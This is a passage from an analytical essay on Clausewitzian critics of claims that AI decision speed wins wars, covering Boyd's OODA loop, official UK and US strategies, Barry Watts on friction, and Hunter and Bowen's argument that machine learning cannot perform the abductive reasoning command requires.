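# Clausewitzian critics of AI speed in war: friction, judgment and command

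## What is the claim about AI speed, and what do Clausewitz's critics set against it?

Many armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence, hoping to decide faster than their enemies. Officials call the expected benefit "decision advantage". They reason that AI shortens the decision cycle, the time from noticing a change to acting on it, and that the side with the shorter cycle wins. Some writers in strategic studies dispute one or both of these claims, drawing on Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), the Prussian officer who wrote *On War*. Clausewitz held that uncertainty, chance, a thinking enemy and the political purpose behind the fighting make real war differ from any plan for it. His modern readers argue that most of these remain even with faster machines.

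### The OODA loop

The belief that tempo wins is older than military AI. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, argued from the late 1970s that combatants repeatedly observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act, a cycle that military writers call the OODA loop. In a slide reproduced in *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2017), he advised a side that wants to win to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better, to get inside the enemy's loop. He reasoned that an enemy facing such a tempo finds the other side's behaviour ambiguous and grows confused. He saw this pattern in cases as different as jet combat over Korea and Germany's defeat of France in 1940.

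The common picture of Boyd's loop, a circle of four steps, encourages readers to treat it as a measure of speed. Boyd meant something looser and took years to define it. *Influence strategies*, an essay on his work, reports that the term appeared by itself on only 5 of the 319 slides that came before his last briefing, finished in January 1996, and that he defined it on none of them. Lucy Suchman (2022), in *Imaginaries of omniscience*, compares the simple circle with the diagram Boyd eventually drew. Orientation is central to that diagram. Culture, past experience and new information all shape it, and it can lead straight to action without a separate decision.

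On this fuller reading, the side that cycles faster can lose. *Speed versus Quickness* describes a contest in which side B cycles faster than side A but moves in the wrong direction, which helps A. Boyd would have credited A with the quicker loop, because A controlled the pace and shape of events. Anyone who cites Boyd in favour of AI therefore needs to explain how the machine improves orientation, as well as how much time it saves.

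### What officials claim

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) lists decision advantage first among the outcomes it seeks from AI. By this the ministry means that forces would operate faster and adapt more readily, because decisions would be better informed and less centralised, and threats would meet "machine-speed responses". The strategy also repeats a warning from a 2021 government paper that future conflicts "may be won or lost on the speed and efficacy" of AI. The ministry's example was a May 2021 exercise in Estonia, where soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tested a machine-learning engine that processed data on terrain and surroundings. The ministry reported that the engine saved significant planning time and produced results at least as good as the human team's, and described the trial as an early step towards "machine-speed command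 and control".

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, had been more cautious a year earlier. In *AI and Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, it forecast faster and more efficient targeting but expected many military uses of AI to complement people rather than replace them.

Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command made the claim on 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. He credited AI with helping American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that Cooper also said the tools turned work of hours or days into seconds, and that American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. The number of targets is evidence of how much a fast staff can strike, but weaker evidence for Cooper's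 assertion that Iran's commanders failed to react in time. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported an 83 per cent fall in Iranian drone attacks, but bombing the launch sites could have caused that fall however quickly the decisions were made.

AI does seem to save staff work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System, a targeting and decision-support program, so that 20 people could do work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. CSET's analysts think similar tools would let the US military revisit the 72-hour timeline it uses to plan each day's air sorties.

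In official language, "speed" can also mean how quickly a force adopts AI, and a force can adopt it faster than its enemy without making better decisions in battle. The US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026 under the slogan "speed wins". It orders officials to manage cycle time and adoption rates "as decisive variables". Most of what follows concerns how quickly the department can field new AI models, with a target of 30 days from public release, and how quickly it can learn from using them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter of 10 June from the ministry's leaders to their staff, mixes the two meanings. It states that AI is "accelerating decision making" and that Britain must adopt it faster than its adversaries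 do.

Officials also expect people to remain involved. Cooper insisted humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. In their 2022 strategy, British officials expected AI to free staff for work that needs "ingenuity, contextual thinking and judgement". Few of these officials promise that a machine will replace a general, so the dispute is narrower than it may appear. It is about how much of a command decision (a choice at any level about how to use force, for which a commander is accountable) depends on work that a machine can speed up.

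### Who the critics are

Barry Watts, a retired US Air Force lieutenant colonel, led a study of operations and effectiveness for the Gulf War Air Power Survey and later headed the Pentagon's Office of Program Analysis and Evaluation. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, the revised edition of a 1996 study, Watts (2004) argues that friction is built into combat and that technology is unlikely to remove it.

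Watts was writing about surveillance and information technology, and he hardly mentioned AI. His opponents were officers who expected new sensors to let a commander "see and understand everything on a battlefield", and analysts who predicted that the "information loop" would shrink to minutes or seconds. Genetic algorithms appear in the study, but as a research tool for theorists of war. Later readers have to extend his argument to apply it to AI. That is easy where AI is meant to provide more information sooner, as the sensors were. It is harder where AI is also meant to interpret the information and propose a plan, because Watts was not considering machines that did this.

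In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, both then at the University of Leicester, call predictions that AI will assist or make command decisions "dangerously wrong". They argue that command depends on abduction, or forming the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence, while machine learning generalises from past cases, and that more data or computing power cannot turn such generalisation into abduction. The article appeared online in August 2023 and in print the following January. Its notes cite both the British strategy of 2022 and the American one of 2018 that preceded it, so the article is clearly responding to the official claims.

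Others draw on Clausewitz more lightly. In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, accepts that AI can raise tempo and generate courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. But he worries about staffs that trust numbers too much, as Robert McNamara's Pentagon trusted body counts in Vietnam. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, whose work on prediction and judgment Hunter and Bowen often cite, conclude that AI makes people more important in war.

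### What they take from *On War*

In *On War*, Clausewitz calls war "nothing but a duel on an extensive scale", in which each side uses force to make the other do its will. Much of the critics' case follows from this. Unlike a river or a mountain range, an enemy watches, adapts and tries to spoil an army's plan, so the result of a move depends on a reply that nobody can calculate beforehand.

Clausewitz also argued that governments fight wars for political aims, and that those aims determine how much violence makes sense. This is partly why actual wars differ from war in pure logic, where nothing limits the force each side will apply. A commander who can strike sooner still has to know what political aim the strikes serve.

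Clausewitz estimated that uncertainty hides about three-quarters of the things on which action in war depends. Olivia Garard points out in *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (2023) that this uncertainty covers a commander's own troops as much as the enemy's. In Watts's reading, bad information leads commanders to make wrong choices and weakens their will to choose at all. Chance adds accidents that no one could have foreseen, which is why Clausewitz compared war to a game of cards, but he also thought an alert commander could exploit a lucky turn.

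Clausewitz called the ability to act well under these conditions military genius. He meant a combination of intellect and temperament, including *coup d'œil*, a rapid and largely intuitive grasp of what matters in a confused situation. The usual term in the modern argument about AI is judgment, the ability to decide what matters and what to do when neither rules nor data settle the question. Experience and realistic exercises can train it. A follower of Clausewitz objects to the idea that speed can replace understanding, but has no reason to prefer slow decisions, since *coup d'œil* is itself quick.

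### From a complaint to a concept

Friction, the idea that ties these difficulties together, began as a complaint about colleagues. On 29 September 1806, while in the field with a grenadier battalion, Clausewitz wrote to his future wife, Marie von Brühl, about his mentor Gerhard von Scharnhorst, who wanted Prussia to use its full strength against Napoleon. Clausewitz complained that the Prussian army had "three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff" and that constant friction with other people's opinions was paralysing a gifted man. He wrote this just over two weeks before France destroyed that army at Jena and Auerstedt. At this point, he used friction to mean obstruction within one's own side.

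He widened the term over the next six years, as Watts recounts. In a lecture at the Berlin war college in 1811, "the friction of the whole machinery" had two sources: chance events, and the many difficulties that keep people from carrying out a precise plan precisely. In April 1812, in an essay for the Prussian crown prince, Clausewitz named eight:

- insufficient knowledge of the enemy
- rumours, including reports from spies and distant observers
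- doubt about one's own strength and position
- the tendency of friendly troops to exaggerate their difficulties
- the gap between expectation and reality
- an army that is never as strong as it looks on paper
- the difficulty of supply
- the temptation to drop a sound plan once the battlefield is in plain view

Only the first two concern information about the enemy, and most of the rest arise on one's own side. A system that finds enemy targets faster does little about the rest, although AI may help with them in other ways, such as ammunition resupply, which is one of CSET's case studies.

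Clausewitz had rival theorists in mind as well as Prussian generals. Henry Lloyd, a veteran of the Seven Years' War, believed that a commander who mastered the data on terrain, marches and supply could open a campaign with mathematical precision. In 1804 Dietrich von Bülow went further and made success depend largely on the angle between two lines drawn to the objective from the ends of the army's base. If the angle was 90 degrees or more, he thought, victory was as certain as anyone could reasonably expect. Scharnhorst taught these theories in Berlin but privately doubted that any theory could remove accident from war, and his pupil Clausewitz developed that doubt into the concept of friction.

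In *On War*, friction covers everything that makes real war differ from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," Clausewitz wrote. The last chapter of the first book, *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, groups danger, bodily effort, information and friction under "a general friction", so he used the word both for the whole and for one of its parts. Friction in the narrow sense is the resistance to effective action that arises inside one's own forces, which he had complained about in 1806. Watts separates the two senses and extends general friction to eight sources of his own.

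Friction in the narrow sense still hinders the tools meant to speed up decisions. In the cases CSET studied, the main obstacle to AI decision support was access to data, which was a harder problem than the software. Much of the data sat in individual units' slides and home-made spreadsheets.

Boyd read *On War* closely and thought it was incomplete. Garard reports that Boyd asked in the margins of his copy why a commander should not "magnify friction" for the enemy as well as overcome his own. Garard answers that friction is a condition of fighting, so no one can use it directly as a weapon, though an adversary can create situations that produce more of it. Boyd and Clausewitz are closer than they appear in the AI debate, because Boyd valued speed largely for leaving the enemy with a false picture of events, which is one of the things Clausewitz meant by friction.

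### Three separate claims

Writers on both sides of the debate often treat three claims as one, though each can be true without the others. The claims are that friction cannot be eliminated, that machines cannot exercise judgment, and that speed does not decide wars.

Even if friction is permanent, the faster side may still win, because its enemy also suffers from friction and may suffer more. Watts accepts this. He thinks shifting the balance of friction between opponents matters more than reducing the total, and he proposes decision-cycle times as a possible measure of friction, so he is not simply an opponent of speed. Permanent friction is also not evidence that machines lack judgment. A machine with excellent judgment would still receive false reports, and its trucks would still break down.

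Speed could decide wars even if machines cannot exercise judgment, as long as they sift the data in seconds and a human commander does the judging. That is roughly how Cooper describes the Iran campaign.

One can argue that speed does not decide wars without appealing to friction or judgment. Both sides may have bought similar machines, so that neither gains much of a lead. The slower side may have more soldiers and shells, or care more about the outcome. An army that plans in seconds and chooses wisely among its plans could still lose if force cannot achieve the war's political aim.

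The three claims also have to be tested with different evidence. Whether friction is permanent has to be judged from the history of campaigns and theories of how combat works. Testing whether speed decides wars requires comparing faster and slower sides, in wargames and in real wars. The claim about judgment depends on what AI systems can do, so it is the most vulnerable to progress in AI. If a machine did show judgment in command, Hunter and Bowen would be wrong, but Watts's case about friction would be unaffected.

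## Why does Barry Watts think technology cannot remove friction?

Watts starts from a broader idea of friction than most officers use. Clausewitz left two overlapping lists of what makes up the "atmosphere" of war. Watts merges them into five sources of general friction, then takes three more from elsewhere in *On War*. His eight sources are:

1. danger, which makes it harder to think clearly and act effectively
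2. physical exertion, which has much the same effect
3. uncertain and imperfect information
4. friction in the narrow sense, the resistance inside one's own forces
5. chance events that nobody can readily foresee
6. physical and political limits on the use of force
7. unpredictability that comes from interaction with the enemy
8. a mismatch between the ends of a war and the means

Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who encouraged the study, worried that the concept of friction covered too much of war to be a precise tool for analysing it. This breadth also makes it easy to defend the claim that friction will persist, because a technology would have to eliminate everything from fatigue to bad policy to disprove it. It is harder to say how much friction remains on each side.

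### The Gulf War test

Watts tested the idea on the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 43 days with stealth aircraft, laser-guided bombs and satellites. The coalition's air forces flew more than 68,000 armed sorties, against fewer than 1,000 by Iraq. Coalition crews still met nearly every problem he remembered from flying F-4s over North Vietnam in 1967–68.

Low cloud over Baghdad ruined or prevented more than half of the planned strikes by F-117 stealth aircraft on the second and third nights. On 25 February, the second day of the ground offensive, commanders cancelled every F-117 sortie because of the weather. They had moved other aircraft to higher altitudes after the first three days to avoid Iraqi guns and missiles. Pilots dropping unguided bombs from well above 10,000 feet struggled to hit bridges or dug-in tanks.

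The coalition could hit what it aimed at, but its planners had a deeper failure in misunderstanding Iraq's nuclear programme as a whole. At the end of the war, American intelligence listed eight nuclear targets and believed that bombing had destroyed five of them. International inspectors later found 39 nuclear facilities at 19 locations. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq had switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, pursued three methods of enrichment at once, and hidden the work behind front companies and decoy buildings.

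The coalition also failed to destroy the Republican Guard, Iraq's best-equipped troops. The Marines planned to reach Kuwait City in three days, while the armoured forces circling from the west expected to need seven to ten days to destroy the Guard. The Iraqis began to withdraw on the night of 25 February. One of the two western corps had halted on its first night, against the intentions of the theatre commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf. By the fourth day he did not know where his leading units were. On 1 March the surviving Iraqi forces still had about 840 tanks outside coalition control, at least 365 of them Republican Guard T-72s. Guard divisions massed on Kuwait's border again in October 1994, and the United States had to send troops back.

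### The comparison with May 1940

These cases show that friction persisted, but not that it was as great as before. Watts has no unit for friction and doubts that a universal one is possible, so he compares 1991 with Germany's defeat of France and the Low Countries in May 1940, a campaign of similar scale that was just as one-sided. His two rough measures are decision-cycle times and "possibility space", the range of workable moves open to each side.

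In 1940 the main German armoured force came through the Ardennes forest, which the Allies thought impassable. On the morning of 13 May, hours before Heinz Guderian's tank corps crossed the Meuse, French commanders still expected the main attack in central Belgium. Watts compares the situation by 15 May to a chess game in which Germany had two moves for each Allied one. He thinks the coalition had a similar or slightly larger advantage in its 1991 ground offensive against Iraq. The losers' options shrank quickly in both campaigns, although Iraq started with more because it could have negotiated its way out of Kuwait. Both winners also let a large force escape. In 1940, about 338,000 Allied troops left through Dunkirk.

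Watts concludes that the gap in friction between winner and loser had changed little in half a century. But two campaigns chosen for their similarity cannot establish a trend. The gap could also have stayed the same even if friction had fallen sharply on both sides.

### From past wars to future ones

Nobody can observe a future war, so Watts makes the rest of his argument indirectly. He looks for limits that resemble friction and asks whether technology could remove them.

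Watts begins with surprise attack. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor found that the United States had never had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy. American codebreakers were reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages. But the useful signals lay among many irrelevant ones, and officials noticed the ones that fit their expectations. Commanders in the Philippines heard about Pearl Harbor nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck them, and were still unprepared, partly because they believed Japan's Zero fighter could not reach them from Formosa. In 1990 Kuwait's rulers had American photographs of Iraqi troops massing on their border, but the day before the invasion they still thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing.

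Watts argues that surprise and wartime friction have the same causes, so it is inconsistent to say that one can be eliminated and the other cannot. He compares eliminating surprise to finding the shortest route through many cities, a problem for which every known exact method quickly becomes impossibly slow as cities are added. The comparison partly undermines his argument, because mathematicians get around the difficulty by accepting approximate answers, as his endnote mentions. A general would likewise gladly accept a reduction in surprises.

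Even a staff free of wishful thinking would lack some vital information. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners cannot match a market, because the knowledge they need is spread among millions of people, and some of it does not exist until those people face a choice. Watts applies this argument to Iraq's Republican Guard in 1991. No analyst could establish then whether the coalition had destroyed enough of it to protect Kuwait, because the answer depended on what Iraq did later.

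Watts adds Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi's example was recognising a friend's face. In the military, aircrew who train together develop a sense of how the others will react in a fight. Watts expected most tacit knowledge to stay beyond the reach of information systems. That expectation looks dated, since computers now recognise faces routinely. His point about time, that no computer can look up a decision the enemy has not yet made, holds up better.

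Human endurance is another limit. The historian Douglas Southall Freeman wrote that Confederate soldiers in the Army of Northern Virginia could stand almost anything for four days but nearly always cracked on the fifth. Watts sees the same pattern in the 1991 Gulf War, when exhausted American officers lost track of their units towards the end of the ground offensive and failed to take a road junction that Schwarzkopf wanted. German tank crews kept going for longer in 1940 by napping whenever they could, so the limit is not rigid.

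### What the air-combat data show

Watts has good numbers only for air combat. He is interested in situation awareness, a crew's grasp of where everyone is, what they are doing and where they will be next. The US Air Force reconstructed the loss of 112 aircraft, 75 North Vietnamese and 37 American, in fights between December 1971 and January 1973. In 67 cases the crew apparently never knew about the attack, and in another 24 it found out too late to defend itself. Together these make up 81 per cent of the losses.

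Better missiles might have changed this pattern. Three American tests bear on the question:

| Test | Design | Planned size | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIMVAL, late 1970s | F-15s and F-14s fought F-5Es, which stood in for Soviet MiG-21s, to compare five infrared missile concepts | 540 engagements, 1,800 sorties | Small hardware advantages tended to disappear as opponents adapted |
| ACEVAL, late 1970s | The same types of aircraft fought with varying numbers on each side and varying help from ground radar | 360 engagements, 1,488 sorties | Human interactions influenced outcomes five times as much as the test variables |
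| AMRAAM evaluation, from 1981 | Crews from operational units fought in simulators, and one side had a new radar-guided missile | Over 1,200 engagements, about 10,000 simulator sorties | Situation awareness was the most important single factor |

AIMVAL and ACEVAL required pilots to identify a target by eye before firing, which put long-range missiles at a disadvantage. The AMRAAM evaluation dropped that rule in half of its standard trials, so it is the stronger evidence. The side with better equipment had better exchange ratios overall, but small differences, above all in awareness, usually decided single fights. Analysts examined about 140 ACEVAL fights of four against four and found none in which the pilots had divided up their targets perfectly. In one practice fight, all eight aircraft were "shot down" in under two minutes.

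The same data are also a good argument for technology, because if awareness decides air combat, a machine that improves awareness is very valuable. In 1993–94 the US Air Force tested JTIDS, a data link that shows each pilot where friends and enemies are and which targets the other pilots have chosen. F-15s with the link beat similar forces without it by at least four to one.

### Small errors and large effects

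Watts's last indirect argument comes from the mathematics of feedback. In some systems where each state determines the next, tiny differences grow until prediction fails. Watts gives the equation xₙ₊₁ = kxₙ(1 − xₙ), where x lies between 0 and 1. The results settle on one number or repeat in a cycle when k is low, but they can become chaotic when k is above about 3.57. At k = 4, the gap between two nearly equal starting values doubles on average with each round, so an error of one part in ten thousand makes the forecast useless after about 15 rounds.

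James Dewar and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, found similar behaviour in a toy battle between Blue and Red. At each step the two armies shrink by a simple rule:

Bₙ₊₁ = Bₙ − Rₙ/2048

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ − Bₙ/512

Each side calls for reinforcements, or withdraws, when its losses or the ratio of forces crosses a set threshold. With Blue starting at 500 troops, Red could win with as few as 884 and lose with as many as 1,623, and the winner changed repeatedly in between. When the researchers scripted the reinforcements in advance instead of tying them to the state of the battle, the erratic results generally disappeared.

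Dewar's team warned against assuming that real battles behave like this. Watts accepts that the model is crude but thinks it illustrates how decisions made in response to events can make a battle unpredictable. Every decision in the model follows a fixed rule with no human involved, much as a simple automated commander's would, and the outcome is still erratic.

### Why relative friction matters more than the total

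Watts cares about the balance of friction between opponents, so he calls the hope of driving one's own friction to near zero "a false issue that diverts attention from the real business of war". That balance favoured both the JTIDS pilots and Guderian. Watts does not conclude that armies should give up on better technology.

This supports part of the case for AI speed. If AI shortens only one side's decision cycle, Watts would expect that side to gain, perhaps by a lot, because small advantages can grow through feedback. He would also expect its lead to narrow once the enemy bought a similar system.

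However, Watts thinks decision-cycle time measures only part of friction. Guderian gained his lead by taking an unexpected route and then pressing on with less than two-thirds of his force and little regard for his flanks. Faster handling of reports would not have given him that lead. Awareness also has limits. A pilot who notices a missile a second before it hits understands the situation perfectly but has no good options left. Possibility space captures this better than cycle time does, but neither measures how well a war's means fit its ends. In his 2004 preface, Watts describes the gap between America's quick victory in Iraq in 2003 and its troubled occupation as friction between ends and means.

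### What happens when machines decide?

Watts assumed that people would be in command. He writes that all eight sources of friction ultimately act by impairing human thought and action. Taken literally, this would mean that an army without people had no friction. His later reconstruction is stronger because he traces friction to human limits, to information scattered across space and time, and to the nonlinear character of combat, and only the first depends on people being present.

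Machines reduce danger and exertion more than the other sources of friction. A machine does not freeze under fire or become exhausted after days of fighting. Uncrewed aircraft could have bombed from low altitude in the 1991 Gulf War, because no pilots would have been lost with them. But soldiers on the ground and the officers supervising the machines would still be frightened and tired.

Technology can reduce some of the friction caused by imperfect information. Software that searches every intercept and photograph might have picked out more of the signals before Pearl Harbor, or noticed that Iraq's purchases did not fit a count of eight nuclear sites. But the software would depend on what the sensors collected, and an enemy can feed them false information. Watts expected digital networks to expand the scope for deception, perhaps enormously.

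Technology changes the form of friction in the narrow sense. Israeli officers who used early drones to look for enemy targets found that their own units were often not where they had reported, and thought correcting those reports was more useful than finding targets. Automation can remove such misunderstandings, but it brings failed data links and software faults. Kunertova and Herzog (2025) find that in Ukraine the fog of war thickens when new weapons do not perform as people expect. A commander may therefore be as unsure how a new machine will perform as how a tired battalion will.

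Chance persists, although its forms can change. Satellite-guided bombs later solved much of the problem that clouds had caused for the F-117s, but they depend on a signal that an enemy can jam. The physical and political limits on force also remain, because a faster computer does not move ammunition across a desert or change what a government will permit.

Interaction with the enemy may become less predictable if both sides automate, because each system would react to the other and people would have less time to notice errors. The toy battle suggests this could happen but does not prove it. The mismatch between ends and means persists because, even if a machine warned that a campaign could not achieve its political aim, a government would still have to choose the aim and heed the warning.

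Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, similarly concludes that new sensors, networks, autonomy and computing appear to reduce some aspects of friction and amplify others, and may add new ones. Carlson and Gurantz (2022), in *Clausewitz in Space*, count reliance on complex technology among four sources of friction in military space operations, though they think technology and training can also help with all four. Watts had also expected new kinds of friction, and wrote that friction held down in one area would "balloon" elsewhere. The new friction may still be less than the old. JTIDS gave its pilots a large net gain, and AI could do the same for a headquarters.

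Gardner expects friction to last as long as humans are involved in war. A war without humans is a harder case. In *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, Compagnoni (2023) accepts that present-day AI leaves Clausewitz's theory intact but argues that a superintelligent, conscious machine might not. Such a machine would adjust to events at once, never tire, and suffer "no friction compared to humans". Two such machines might even calculate who would win and then, instead of fighting, each destroy the forces it would have lost.

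Compagnoni concedes, citing Watts, that nonlinear dynamics make perfect knowledge impossible even for a superintelligent commander. The remaining claim is about relative friction, and it is plausible that such a commander could have an enormous advantage over a human one. It would fare worse against an equal, because the other machine could hide its reserves and change its plans. The bloodless settlement would also require each machine to disclose its true strength, even though either could get better terms by exaggerating.

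## Why do Hunter and Bowen say machine learning cannot command?

Most of Watts's limits on technology lie in war itself, in things like the enemy, the weather and tired soldiers. Hunter and Bowen add a limit that lies in the machine. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, they argue that machine learning uses the wrong kind of logic for command:

1. War demands decisions based on abductive logic.
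2. Machine learning relies on inductive logic.
3. Neither form of logic can replace the other.
4. So more data or computing power will not produce a machine commander, whether tactical or strategic.

The fourth step of the argument follows from the first three only if a system that learns by induction can reason only by induction. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on this unstated assumption.

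Hunter and Bowen say Erik Larson's book *The Myth of AI* gave them the "initial spark" for the article. They are more sceptical than Adam Aycock and William Glenney, who wrote that AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at the board game Go, "ain't warfare, and it ain't strategy", but seemed to accept that AI had some tactical skill. Hunter and Bowen call this view "not pessimistic enough" because it does not examine the logic of the machine's decisions.

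### Deduction, induction and abduction

The conclusion of a deduction must be true if its premises are. If tanks need a bridge to cross a river and every bridge is down, the tanks cannot cross. Induction means "inferring a general law or principle from the observation of particular instances", a dictionary definition adopted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*. An officer who has seen enemy tanks move before dawn on ten days and expects the same on the eleventh is using induction.

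The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave abduction its logical form. Someone observes a surprising fact, sees that it would be unsurprising if some hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) recounts Peirce's view that deduction proves what must be, induction shows what is, and abduction merely suggests what may be. He also thought that only abduction introduces new ideas.

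Peirce sometimes described abduction as forming a hypothesis and sometimes as choosing one. Most scholars think he meant forming one. Many later philosophers also include choosing one, following Gilbert Harman's 1965 account of "inference to the best explanation", in which a hypothesis must explain the evidence better than its rivals.

Hunter and Bowen use "abduction" more loosely than Peirce does. William Barry and Blair Wilcox of the US Army War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, quote them as defining induction as "deciding based on predictions drawn from prior observation" and abduction as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable". Peirce's abduction ends in a suspicion, but theirs also includes acting on it. A machine might be good at one kind of abduction and bad at the other.

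### An example: vehicles leaving a town

Suppose a staff receives a report that enemy vehicles left a town at night. The enemy may be withdrawing, moving the force to another part of the front, or staging a feint to draw an attack. The staff gives each explanation a prior, its probability before the report came in, and a likelihood, the chance of seeing such a departure if that explanation is true. Using Bayes' rule, the staff multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the sum of the three products, here 0.63, to get the updated probability, or posterior.

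| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Redeployment | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Feint | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

A machine can do this calculation instantly, but the calculation only ranks explanations already on the list. An explanation missing from the list has a probability of zero, however much evidence arrives.

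Now an officer suggests that a fresh unit is relieving the garrison, and that observers saw only the outgoing vehicles. She gives this explanation a prior of 0.2 and a likelihood of 0.9, and cuts the other three priors by a fifth so that all four sum to 1. After the update, the probability of withdrawal drops to 0.35 and the probability of relief is 0.26.

The new explanation matters most when the commander has to act. A dawn attack should go well if the garrison has left and badly if it has not. With three explanations, the odds that it has left are six to one, so attacking makes sense unless a repulse would be more than six times as bad as taking the town would be good. Adding the fourth explanation lowers the odds to about 1.7 to one. A commander who thinks a repulse would be three times as bad should therefore attack if there are only three explanations, but wait if the fourth is included.

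A program can apply that figure of three, but someone has to set it by weighing what the town is worth to the campaign, what reserves remain and how many casualties the government will accept. That person must also take responsibility for the result. So Hunter and Bowen's argument involves two separate disputes, over who thinks of the fourth explanation and who decides what to risk on it.

### Games, war and "kitsch"

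War differs from chess and Go, though optimists about military AI often cite its victories at those games. In both games, the players can see the whole board, the rules fix the legal moves and what counts as winning, and a program can play itself millions of times. A commander sees only part of the field, faces an enemy who can invent moves, and cannot replay the war to gather more data. Hunter and Bowen add that the optimists choose their games selectively, since many manual wargames carefully simulate friction.

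Even in Go, a clever opponent can exploit what a program has not learned. Hunter and Bowen cite a human player's 2023 win over a leading Go program. According to an essay in Military Strategy Magazine, the player built a large loop of stones while distracting the program in a corner. The same essay describes US Marines who got past an experimental detection system by turning somersaults and hiding under cardboard boxes. An enemy in wartime would have strong reasons to look for similar gaps.

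Hunter and Bowen's more ambitious argument concerns undecidability, which they call "the biggest hurdle we identify". They cite a 2019 proof by Alex Churchill and colleagues that players of the card game *Magic: The Gathering* can arrange the cards so that the game carries out any computation a computer could, so no program can work out the outcome of every position. War is presumably no easier to predict than the card game.

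But no human can follow a procedure that solves every position either, and people still play *Magic* well. A commander needs a good move in the situation at hand, and the proof does not rule out a machine that finds one.

The article's subtitle refers to "kitsch visions of war". Kitsch usually means art that pleases by leaving out whatever is difficult. A vision of war would be kitsch if it showed every target on a clean screen and left out the enemy's response. Hunter and Bowen argue in their abstract that many defence leaders hold a false view of both AI and war.

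Hunter and Bowen's argument allows for military AI in tasks where new cases resemble old ones, such as translating intercepted messages or predicting which engine parts will fail. Angry Planet's podcast interview with them, *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions*, lists "the very real military uses of AI" among its topics.

The same list includes "Targeting things is a command decision", so the argument applies far below the rank of general. On the podcast's broader view, a program that picks targets is already taking part in the command decision, whereas many officials treat a list of recommended targets as staff work that a human then approves. Johnson (2022), whom Hunter and Bowen cite, similarly expects the line between machines that analyse data and humans who decide to blur increasingly.

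### Does war demand abduction?

The first premise is plausible for the hardest decisions. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues for abductive reasoning, and intelligence analysts face the same problem as the staff watching the town. Shaheer Ahmad (2026), writing in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, restates Hunter and Bowen's argument and applies it to the 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan. He says both sides abandoned their established patterns of escalation and fired surface-to-surface missiles at each other's military sites for the first time. A forecast based on their earlier crises would have missed this.

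But commanders and their staffs do much else. Barry and Wilcox give the example of working out how long an infantry brigade needs to travel from an airport to its objective, and how much fuel and ammunition it will use. They estimate that a talented planner needs several hours for this and that suitable software could do it in seconds. This calculation is mostly deduction from known quantities. Hunter and Bowen accept that command needs "multiple kinds of logical inference", so the first premise cannot mean that every decision is abductive.

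The narrower premise is that commanders must make some decisions that require abduction. If machines cannot perform abduction, they cannot replace the commander, but they could still save a headquarters many hours, which is all that most official claims about AI speed require.

### Does learning by induction limit a machine to induction?

Quillette's *The Case Against the Case Against AI* (2022) summarizes Larson's warning about induction. A model built on past data looks good until conditions change, and may then fail when the stakes are highest. The danger is real, but it concerns how reliable a model's conclusions are, and an unreliable reasoner may still form hypotheses.

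Knowing how a system learns is not enough to tell what it can do. A language model learns largely by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection that includes medical diagnoses, detective stories and scientific arguments. Predicting such text well may require some ability to produce explanations. Humans also learn from past experience, but few people would conclude that they can only generalise from it.

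Some theorists reject the second premise. *The Incalculability of the Generated Text* reports Luciana Parisi's view that machine learning relies on abduction as well as induction. In ordinary programming, a person writes a procedure and the computer works out the result. In machine learning, the computer starts from results and looks for a procedure that would produce them, which resembles Peirce's move from a fact to a hypothesis. The resemblance is loose, because a procedure can fit the data without explaining anything. Testing trained systems is a better way to settle whether they can propose good explanations.

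### What the tests show

In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 50 problems from each of 27 sets, which ranged from medical diagnosis to faults in computer systems. In some tasks the models chose among explanations, and in others they wrote their own. Another model compared most of the written explanations with a reference answer.

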